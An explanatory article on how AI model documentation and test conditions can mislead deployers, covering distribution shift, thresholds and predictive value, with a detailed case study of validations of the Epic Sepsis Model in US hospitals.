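# Deploying AI systems under conditions different from testing: how misread documentation leads to unsafe use

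## What model documents say and what a test score depends on

Model documentation describes an AI system's purpose, the tests its developer ran and the circumstances in which it is likely to fail. Organisations depend on it whenever they use a system they did not build. A hospital that buys a diagnostic program usually cannot inspect the training data or repeat the developer's trials, so it relies on the developer's report. That report covers one test of one version of the software, using data from a particular group of people. If the hospital's patients, cameras or staff differ from those in the test, the published score may be a poor guide to how well the program will work there.

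The *developer* builds the model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use. Often an *integrator*, a company that builds another developer's model into its own product, comes between them. The *evaluated conditions* of a reported result are the data, population, settings, surrounding software and users behind it. Documents matter for safety largely because most deployers cannot learn those conditions any other way.

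### The documents and their readers

The best-known format is the *model card*, a short document, usually written by the developer, that gives a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). Commercial face-analysis systems had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and this came to light only after release, when the people affected reported it. Mitchell and colleagues drew partly on electronics datasheets, which give a component's performance under different test conditions. They proposed a card of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

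Several of these sections describe the conditions under which the model was evaluated. "Evaluation data" covers which dataset the developer used, why they chose it, and how they prepared it. "Metrics" covers the measures and any cut-off applied to the model's scores. "Factors" covers the groups of people, instruments and environments that could affect performance. In that section, developers list the factors they think relevant separately from the factors they tested, and explain any gap. In the example card for a smile detector, the developers tested the detector on photographs of celebrities and broke the results down by age and gender. They also listed skin type, camera and lighting as likely to matter, but did not measure their effects, and noted that the dataset had no labels for them.

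Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers ranging from engineers choosing a component to policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions. Developers have since followed their template loosely. Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, displays each model's README file under the label "Model Card" but does not check its content or structure on publication, according to *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022). Google's current guide for readers describes four broad parts of a card and states that "some" cards address the factors that might limit performance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) compared documents from five leading developers and found that Google's for Gemini 3 had detailed sections on architecture and sustainability, while xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and misuse. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel,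 Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 96.5% of the published results it catalogued lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them.

A *system card* is a longer report, published with a major AI model, on how the developer tested it and what risks it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers seven areas, and the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. A short passage near the front says that the results come from the final version of the model unless a section notes otherwise, and that each section states which of two configurations was tested, the one with fuller safeguards or the one without. OpenAI places comparable statements beside the results they qualify. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the introduction to one set of safety scores explains that the company ran the tests without its system-level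 safeguards, on conversations it had picked because earlier models handled them badly. The error rates are therefore "not representative of average production traffic". Someone who copies the scores without that caveat will make the model look worse than it is in ordinary use, and leaving out test conditions can just as easily make a model look better than it is.

Customers, regulators, journalists and safety researchers all read system cards, but probably few of them read one in full. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, admitted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that he had skipped parts of a 319-page card. A hospital manager or a small software firm is unlikely to be more thorough.

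*Instructions for use* are the more formal counterpart for regulated products, and the provider writes them for the deployer. The EU's AI Act requires them for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, they must state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy against which the provider tested it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also give performance for specific groups and specifications for the input data. These requirements come close to a legal definition of evaluated conditions. Under the Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must use the system according to the instructions, monitor its operation, and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. These duties are not yet binding. The Slovenian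 regulator AKOS reports in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for one group of systems and to 2028 for the rest.

Integrators get less information, although the European Commission's text of *Recital 101* recognises that they need to understand the models they build on. The European Commission's text of *Annex XII* lists the minimum that a general-purpose model's developer must give them. The list includes permitted uses, architecture, input formats, licence and the data used in training and testing, but not test results, so an integrator could receive everything on it without seeing any scores.

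The manufacturer writes the *manual* for the person who operates the finished product, such as a driver or a nurse. It tends to state the permitted conditions of use (which roads, which patients) but leave out the measurements behind them, so the reader has to take the limits on trust.

### Why a score belongs to its test

Statisticians describe the test and the use of a model as two sources of cases. Let *x* stand for an input, such as a photograph, and *y* for the correct answer. The test cases come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which fixes how often each combination of input and answer turns up. For a model *h*, Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, define the true error as the probability of a wrong answer on a case drawn from that distribution:

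R_P(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody knows P in full. The developer instead sets aside *m* cases that the model did not see in training and reports the share it gets wrong:

estimated error = (number of cases where h(x) ≠ y) / m

The deployer's cases come from another distribution, Q(x, y), and the errors that reach patients or customers occur at the rate R_Q(h). The test result estimates R_P(h), so it carries no guarantee about R_Q(h) unless Q equals P, and a bigger test set drawn from P does not help. Suppose a developer finds a 5% error rate on 10,000 test cases. The usual 95% margin is about 0.4 percentage points either way, but it covers only the random variation from sampling P. The error rate in use could still be 12%.

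Readers can't always tell from a benchmark's name which problems the developer sampled. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics problems. The number is the model's accuracy on a particular version, MATH-500, as reported by one testing firm. Another score labeled "MATH" might be based on different problems or a different marking rule.

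Any difference between P and Q is called *distribution shift*. There are several kinds, depending on which part of the distribution changes.

In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, while the relation between input and answer, P(y | x), stays the same. This happens when a plant-identification app was tested on sunny photographs but people use it at dusk. The photographs look different, but the correct answer for a nettle is still "nettle".

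In *label shift*, also called prevalence shift or prior-probability shift, the mix of correct answers, P(y), changes, but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. For example, a developer may test a spam filter on a collection that is half spam, and an office may then install it where one message in fifty is spam.

*Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), so the same input now has a different right answer. This happens to a program that labels flats as cheap or expensive from their listings when rents rise, because a listing that was expensive two years ago is now cheap. Terminology varies, and Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, reserve "concept drift" for cases in which both P(x) and P(y | x) change.

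The kinds are less separate than the list suggests. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x) = P(x | y) × P(y) / P(x), so when spam becomes rarer, a given suspicious-looking message is also less likely to be spam, even though spammers write exactly as before. Pure label shift is distinguished by a constant P(x | y), the appearance of each class. A deployer can carry over from the developer's document only what stays constant.

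Bayram and Ahmed describe the standard correction for covariate shift, which weights each case by how much more common its input is in the new setting than in the old one, w(x) = q(x) / p(x). Engineers use it mostly in training, but the same arithmetic can turn a published test result into an estimate for a particular deployment. For example, a card for a camera system might report 4% error in daylight and 20% at night, from a test in which 90% of the images were taken in daylight. The overall error is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6%. A deployer who takes half of its images at night should expect 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%, assuming that its night images resemble the developer's. The deployer can't calculate this estimate from the overall error alone, which is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to report the results by group and environment that Mitchell and colleagues wanted in every card.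 If the developer tested no night images, p(x) is zero for half of the deployer's inputs, and no weighting can make up for the missing results.

The effect of covariate shift on a model's performance is hard to predict. Bayram and Ahmed trained several common classifiers on 20,000 artificial data points, then tested them on points from a distribution that had been moved, stretched or rotated. The rule linking inputs to labels stayed the same. On problems with two input variables, random forests, the most robust method, lost between 0.1% and 2.08% on their performance measures. With four variables, most losses exceeded 25%, and the complexity of the rule had the largest effect. These are toy problems, and real systems have thousands of inputs or more. Still, the results give a deployer reason not to assume either that any shift will ruin a model or that a good model will be unaffected.

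Label shift is easier to correct for if the document gives the right two numbers, as the next part shows. Concept shift is the worst case because the old answers are wrong for the new setting, so reanalyzing the old results can't reveal the resulting errors. It requires *local validation*, which means testing the system on the deployer's own data before relying on it. For concept shift, that data must include new cases with new correct answers.

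Sometimes the model itself differs between testing and deployment. In June 2026 Anthropic released one set of model weights under two names, Claude Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that safeguards on Fable 5 detect cybersecurity requests, which the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answers instead. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scores far above Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic labels which configuration each test used. A customer who misses the label on a Mythos 5 score would credit Fable 5 with abilities its users can't access, even if the customer's tasks matched the test tasks.

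### Thresholds, alerts and prevalence

Many systems in medicine and policing produce a score and raise an alert or report a match when it exceeds a chosen *threshold*. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags at a given threshold, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Lowering the threshold flags more true cases but also more non-cases, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. A sensitivity quoted without its threshold and specificity means little, since a system that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted model cards to state the threshold and the reason for choosing it, and suggested that digital cards include a slider so readers could see how the error rates change with the threshold.

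The person who receives an alert has a different question: is this one right? The answer is the *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of a system's alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity and specificity and also on *prevalence*, the share of true cases among everyone the system examines. True alerts make up sensitivity × prevalence of the whole population. False alerts come from the remaining people, 1 − prevalence, of whom the system wrongly flags 1 − specificity. Hence, in shortened form,

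PPV = (sens × prev) / (sens × prev + (1 − spec) × (1 − prev))

A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity might be tested in a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, then used for general screening where 2% do.

| Per 1,000 people examined | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 180 | 18 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
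| All alerts | 260 | 116 |
| PPV | 69% | 16% |

The software, threshold and overall accuracy are the same in both columns. The system classifies 900 people in 1,000 correctly in each setting. Yet about two in three alerts are right in the clinic, compared with about one in six in the screening programme. Staff who learned to trust the alerts in the clinic would trust them too much in the screening programme, and staff who first used the system in the screening programme might soon start ignoring them. Accuracy is an especially poor guide when cases are rare. At 2% prevalence, a program that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate.

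This is pure label shift, and a deployer can correct for it by hand, given the sensitivity, the specificity and a fair estimate of local prevalence. A PPV copied from the document cannot be used for this correction because it depends on the test population's prevalence. The same applies to the false discovery rate, which is 1 − PPV and appears on the specimen card for the smile detector. The correction also assumes that sensitivity and specificity are fixed, which holds only if the sick and the healthy each look the same in both places. Patients in a specialist clinic often have more advanced disease than people found by screening, and advanced disease is generally easier to detect. When a model tested in such a clinic is used for screening, sensitivity therefore drops along with prevalence, and the true PPV is even lower than the formula predicts.

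Nearly every medical model's documentation also reports the *AUC*, short for area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Developers like the AUC because it requires no threshold and summarizes how well the scores separate the two groups across all possible cut-offs. It also stays the same under pure label shift. For the same reasons, a deployer cannot use it to estimate how many alerts will arrive each day or how many of them will be false. Those numbers depend on prevalence and on the threshold, and hospitals running the same alarm have chosen different thresholds. The AUC also depends on who counts as a non-case. If the developer fills that group with young, healthy volunteers, the two groups are easier to separate, and the AUC rises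 even though the model has not improved.

### Five documentation failures and an unnoticed change

When a system does badly in conditions unlike those of its test, the information the deployer needed may have been missing, wrong, not passed on, misread or disregarded. It may also be that the document was sound and people followed it, but the conditions changed without anyone noticing. The table gives an invented example of each case, with the sort of evidence that would establish it.

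| What happened | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | A card gives one accuracy figure and no account of whose photographs the developer used. | The version available at the time of purchase lacks the fact. |
| Wrong | A card reports a score from a test with faulty settings. | A rerun, the test records or the developer's own correction contradicts the card. |
| Not passed on | An integrator sells a translation product and leaves out the model developer's warning about legal texts. | The warning is in the developer's document and absent from everything the deployer received. |
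| Misread | A manager takes "90% accurate" to mean that nine alerts in ten are right. | Minutes, training slides or interviews show the mistaken belief. |
| Disregarded | A forum lets a toxicity filter delete comments unreviewed, though its card rules out fully automated moderation. | Staff knew of the limit and went ahead. |
| Unnoticed change | A clinic replaces its cameras a year after a careful local trial. | Performance matched the document at first and fell after a datable event. |

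Even well-resourced developers publish wrong information about their models, as their own change logs show. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a set of health-related tests, on 22 September because it had run the earlier evaluations with a misconfiguration. Two days after releasing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected a misstated effort setting for one test and figures labelled with the wrong configuration. In an earlier case, Anthropic had stated in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it trained the model only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. It withdrew the statement because it had also trained on the public test portion, though the scores it reported came from a separate set not used in training. The developers deserve credit for publishing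 these corrections, but anyone investigating a failure now has to find out which version the deployer read. A hospital that consulted the Astra card on 10 September would have seen different health scores from one that consulted it two weeks later.

After a failure, it can be hard to tell whether a deployer misread a warning or ignored it. Both can lead to the same action, and people who ignored a warning have a motive to claim they misunderstood it, so records from before the failure are better evidence than later recollections. It can also be hard to divide the fault when a deployer misread an ambiguous sentence that the developer could have written more clearly. One way is to ask similar readers with no stake in the matter what the document means. If most of them make the same mistake, the fault lies largely with the writing. Fault is similarly hard to assign when a limit is buried deep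 in a long system card, because the developer has technically disclosed it.

Several failures can also occur together. An integrator may drop a warning that the deployer would have ignored anyway, in which case the missing warning explains less than it seems to. Showing that a defective document caused harm therefore also requires evidence that the deployer would have acted differently with a better one, such as a comparable organisation that received the information and chose a different threshold or declined to buy.

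Deployers can detect a change they missed at the time only if they have been collecting performance data. If measured performance starts to fall in the week of a software update or equipment change, the timing suggests that the change is the cause. Poor performance from the first day suggests a problem with the document or the decision to buy the system. Deployers need both local validation at the start and some monitoring afterwards to tell these cases apart.

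## A sepsis alarm in US hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell early whether a patient has sepsis, so hospitals want software that warns them. Many use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose electronic health record software runs in more than half of US hospitals. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

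Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient visits and stays at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade magazine Healthcare Innovation. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that estimates a patient's risk by weighting and combining facts from their record, such as age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and drugs ordered. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100. It alerts staff when the score reaches the hospital's threshold, which Epic suggested setting between 5 and 8.

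Epic's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, and outsiders had little evidence to check these figures against. According to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, the University of Michigan researchers who later tested the model wrote that "only limited information is publicly available" about its performance. They also complained of an "underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents", in a passage reprinted in the American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare*.

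### The Michigan validation

Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, which was already using it. They published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

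The model therefore flagged 843 sepsis cases, and its PPV was 843 / 6,971, or 12%. It caught 33% of the cases, while an alarm that picked 18% of stays at random would have caught about 18%. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics, so there were about 38 alerts for every patient whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

Some press coverage misread these figures. Tech Brew (2021) wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", mistaking the AUC for the share of correct answers. By the counts above, the model classified 80% of stays correctly at that threshold, and a program that never raised an alert would have been correct for 93%. Pew wrote that the model had identified just 7% of the septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, and Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, made a similar statement.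 But the 7% is 183 divided by all 2,552 sepsis cases, including those that doctors treated promptly.

### Where the gap came from

Epic had counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital billed it as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, objected in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes are a poor guide to who was ill. His team used a composite definition with two parts: the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a diagnosis code, which counted only with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

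In a Colorado study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) defined sepsis by diagnosis codes alone and found it in 18% of 8,206 hospitalisations. One co-author worked for Epic. The model had an AUC of 0.73 and, at a threshold of 5, a sensitivity of 66% and a PPV of 44%. Much of that PPV is due to the high prevalence. The results imply a specificity of about 81%, and with the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be only 21% if 7% of patients had sepsis, as at Michigan. The use of diagnosis codes may not explain all the extra cases, because four of the 15 units in the study were intensive care units, where patients are sicker.

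The two tests also used different definitions of when sepsis begins. Epic set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs, so the score could rise because a doctor had already recognised the problem. Researchers call this *label leakage*, meaning that the inputs contain information about the outcome being predicted. In Colorado, the score reached the threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis.

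Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured the effect of timing at Michigan. They calculated the model's performance three times on 77,582 hospitalisations, 4.9% of them with sepsis, each time using the highest score up to a different cut-off point in the stay.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
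| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital, the software and the threshold of 6 are the same in every row. The AUC is 0.25 lower in the second row than in the first, a larger difference than the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's in 2021. In the last row, the model does no better than chance. That row matters most for an early warning because in 85% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a test or treatment that suggested sepsis before the patient met the criteria.

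Leakage explains only part of the last drop. A record also holds less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used no treatment data, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC fell by 0.15 for Epic's model and by 0.09 for the comparison model, so perhaps 0.06 of the drop for Epic's model came from relying on clinicians' decisions. This estimate is rough because the models also differed in other ways.

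The PPV also depends on how long after an alert sepsis is counted. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The PPV was 7.6% if they counted only sepsis within six hours of an alert and 31.4% if they counted sepsis at any time in the stay. The larger figure includes alerts that came after the onset of sepsis, which happened in half of the sepsis cases with an alert.

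Finally, Michigan's patients differed from those in Epic's original data. Michigan was not one of the three health systems that supplied that data, and it is a large academic centre with many complicated cases. A later study of the model's first version covered nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A difference only in how common sepsis is, known as label shift, would not produce this pattern because it leaves the AUC unchanged. The researchers attribute the pattern to the difficulty of telling sepsis apart from the other problems of very sick patients. If they are right, the patients without sepsis also differed between hospitals.

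### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings in a statement quoted by Jercich. The company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical" approach, without the analysis and tuning that a hospital must do before real use. It argued that their low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and ward nurses would need a higher one. It also said that customers had "complete transparency" into the model, and that in live use the alarm would probably have identified the 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed.

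Epic was right that each hospital has to choose its own threshold, and 183 patients is a real benefit if the alerts would have changed their care. But Kamran and colleagues report that Michigan's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6 for the hospital's own alerts, and it was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases than the 67% missed at 6, and the AUC would still have been 0.63.

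Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and attributed the gap to definitions: "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." On this account, Epic correctly reported in its sheet how well the model identified billed sepsis, with onset timed by when clinicians acted. A hospital that wanted to know whether the alarm would identify sepsis before its doctors did needed a different test.

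### The second version at four health systems

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper came out, and released it in 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new model uses Sepsis-3, a 2016 international consensus definition, which Epic pointed out did not exist when it developed the first model. To apply Sepsis-3 to records, researchers usually look for a suspected infection (staff took a culture and gave antibiotics) and a rise of at least two points on a scale of organ dysfunction. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, citing company documents, that Epic made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and now recommended training it on a hospital's own data before clinical use.

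By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested the new model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Georgia and MetroHealth in Ohio. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients. At each site, the researchers found the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases and calculated the other measures at that threshold.

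| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Sepsis incidence in the test | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, over 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

This time the vendor's figures and the independent ones roughly agree. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its internal validation. Wong and colleagues cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people at the company as the source for those figures. The new model also performed better than the old one, which ran silently on the same encounters and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%.

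Comparing the new AUCs with the 0.63 from 2021 would exaggerate the improvement. The earlier study covered only admitted patients, whereas the 2026 study included people who went home from the emergency department, and sepsis is easy to rule out in most of them. Including them can raise the AUC considerably. Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system where 68% of encounters ended with discharge from the emergency department. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

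Michigan's PPV follows from three other numbers in its column. With a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 83% and an incidence of 4.1%,

PPV = (0.60 × 0.041) / (0.60 × 0.041 + 0.17 × 0.959) = 0.0246 / 0.1876 ≈ 13%

That means about 25 correct alerts, 163 false alerts and 16 missed cases per 1,000 encounters. A higher AUC does not guarantee a higher PPV. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four but a lower PPV than OHSU, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

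The 4.1% incidence leaves out some of Michigan's septic patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of septic patients met the sepsis criteria within that hour and without a count, so the researchers excluded them. The full incidence was 5.9%, but using it in the formula would give a PPV of 18%, which is too high. The 60% sensitivity also applies only to the remaining patients. If the excluded patients had no reliable warning, the alarm caught about 42% of all Michigan's septic patients. Epic had disclosed the limitation, but a hospital could measure its effect only with local data, because the effect depends on how quickly the hospital draws and tests blood. At Emory, the limitation affected only 10% of cases.

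### Why a borrowed threshold fails

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, because it needed a threshold as low as 14 to catch that many. Emory would have caught more than 60% with Michigan's threshold, but with more false alarms. The size of these changes would depend on how the scores are spread at each site.

A score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis, but the score looks like a percentage, so hospitals may be tempted to copy each other's thresholds. Michigan and Emory also have different models after local tuning, so they can calculate the same score in different ways. Even one organisation may need several thresholds. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9 for all encounters and 18 for patients admitted from the emergency department.

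According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), Epic recommends a threshold of 25 for a hospital's initial evaluation. At Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system near Boston that tested the model without local tuning, this threshold gave a sensitivity of 62%. In the four-system study, it would have given a sensitivity below 60% at Michigan and above 60% at the other three systems. It is a reasonable place to start a local test, but a hospital that skipped the test would not know whether its own sensitivity was above or below 60%.

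Staffing matters too, since an alert does no good if nobody is free to respond. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examines Epic scores from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, which were considering the model for their warning system. It finds that thresholds chosen from predictions alone perform worse than thresholds that also account for how many alerts staff can handle. Two hospitals with identical patients could therefore need different thresholds if one had more nurses. The paper also finds that a model with a higher AUC can produce a less effective warning system.

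### Scoring a stay or scoring an alert

Most of the figures above treat a whole hospital stay as one case. If the score crosses the threshold at any time before sepsis begins, the stay counts as a success. But a nurse who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to become septic. Wong and colleagues therefore also used the same thresholds to judge each 15-minute prediction separately, by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

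When an alert counted as correct only if sepsis began within four hours, the positive predictive value (PPV) fell to between 2% and 4%, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The range was 21 to 35 alerts with a 12-hour limit, and 4 to 8 when sepsis at any later point in the stay counted. Suppose a patient's score crosses the threshold on Monday and sepsis begins on Thursday. Monday's alert is correct in the per-stay count but a false alarm in the four-hour count, where any other high score more than four hours before onset is also a false alarm.

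Which count to use depends on what staff do with an alert. The per-stay figure suits a decision such as putting a patient on a watch list. The four-hour figure is more relevant if each alert sends someone to the bedside, but it probably overstates the interruptions, because few hospitals would repeat an alert every 15 minutes for a patient staff had just examined.

Tuttle and colleagues compared per-patient and per-prediction scoring on 31,951 stays at Tufts. The AUC was 0.86 per patient but 0.62 per prediction. The PPV fell from 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every correct one, to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one. They argue that the per-patient method makes a model look better than it is. For septic patients, it used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it didn't count earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tended to leave sooner, after a median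 of under five hours compared with almost seven days for septic patients, so they had less time to trigger a false alarm.

The AUC of 0.62 is well below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues found per prediction. The lack of tuning at Tufts may partly explain this. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. High scores and sepsis both cluster early in a stay, so comparing new arrivals with patients who have been there for days probably improves a model's measured performance. Hourly averaging removes that advantage. Such differences in method are common. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* describes intensive-care studies that test a model at a fixed number of hours before onset and others that use the peak score.

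Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden, and Wong and colleagues recommend this. In their simulation, muting alerts for eight hours after each one greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low. At Tufts, simulated muting lowered the per-prediction AUC to 0.53, barely above chance. Tuttle and colleagues suspect that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should test the model with muting switched on.

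### Three definitions, one set of scores

Dutta and colleagues tested how much the choice of definition matters when nothing else changes. Mass General Brigham had trained the second version on its own patients, using Sepsis-3. The model ran silently for about five months in 2024, and the researchers then compared its scores for 198,494 encounters with three definitions of sepsis. These were Sepsis-3, SEP-1 (the basis for hospital quality reporting to Medicare) and the Adult Sepsis Event (the CDC's surveillance definition).

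| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model had its best AUC on SEP-1 and its best PPV on Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained to predict. SEP-1 counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, which lowers the model's PPV on SEP-1. A vendor could truthfully advertise any of these AUCs, but a hospital focused on Medicare reporting would need the results for a different definition than a hospital that wanted to find every Sepsis-3 case.

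The Sepsis-3 definition still depends on clinicians' decisions. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, a patient counts only if staff eventually order cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody treats is not recorded as sepsis. Singh had objected that Epic's first model learned to predict the sepsis that doctors recognised, and part of his objection also applies to the tests of the second model.

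The timing problem seems smaller in the new version. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUC for Sepsis-3 held up when they used only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, but dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. They nevertheless conclude that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result.

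### What went wrong, and what local testing fixed

It would be inaccurate to call the first version's information sheet wrong, since even its critics accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms. Very little information was public, but customers may have received more. Epic claimed to be fully transparent with them, and the Michigan team knew enough about the original definition to criticise it.

Some hospitals probably misread the AUC as a measure of early warning, but proving this would require records of what their buyers believed in 2018 or 2019. The evidence that hospitals disregarded the need for testing is stronger. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, and Epic maintained that its model needed tuning before use. But Epic didn't advise training the model on local data until the second version, so hospitals that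 installed the first can't be blamed for ignoring that advice. Epic also recommended a narrow range of thresholds for the first version, which may have made local testing seem less necessary.

Local validation lets a hospital choose a threshold for its own patients and count the alerts before nurses start receiving them. The benefit of tuning the model locally is less clear. All four systems in the 2026 study had tuned the model, so the study can't show how it would have performed without tuning. The untuned model at Tufts had a per-patient AUC of 0.86, within the range of the tuned models, though Tufts had different patients and tested the model slightly differently.

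Neither step made most alerts correct. At Mass General Brigham, the PPV never exceeded 50%, even at thresholds that few patients reached. Validation also doesn't show whether the alarm helps patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study suggesting that the Epic model improved outcomes. It compared patients before and after the first version was introduced, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. The study identified sepsis by billing codes, and Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alarm saved no lives.

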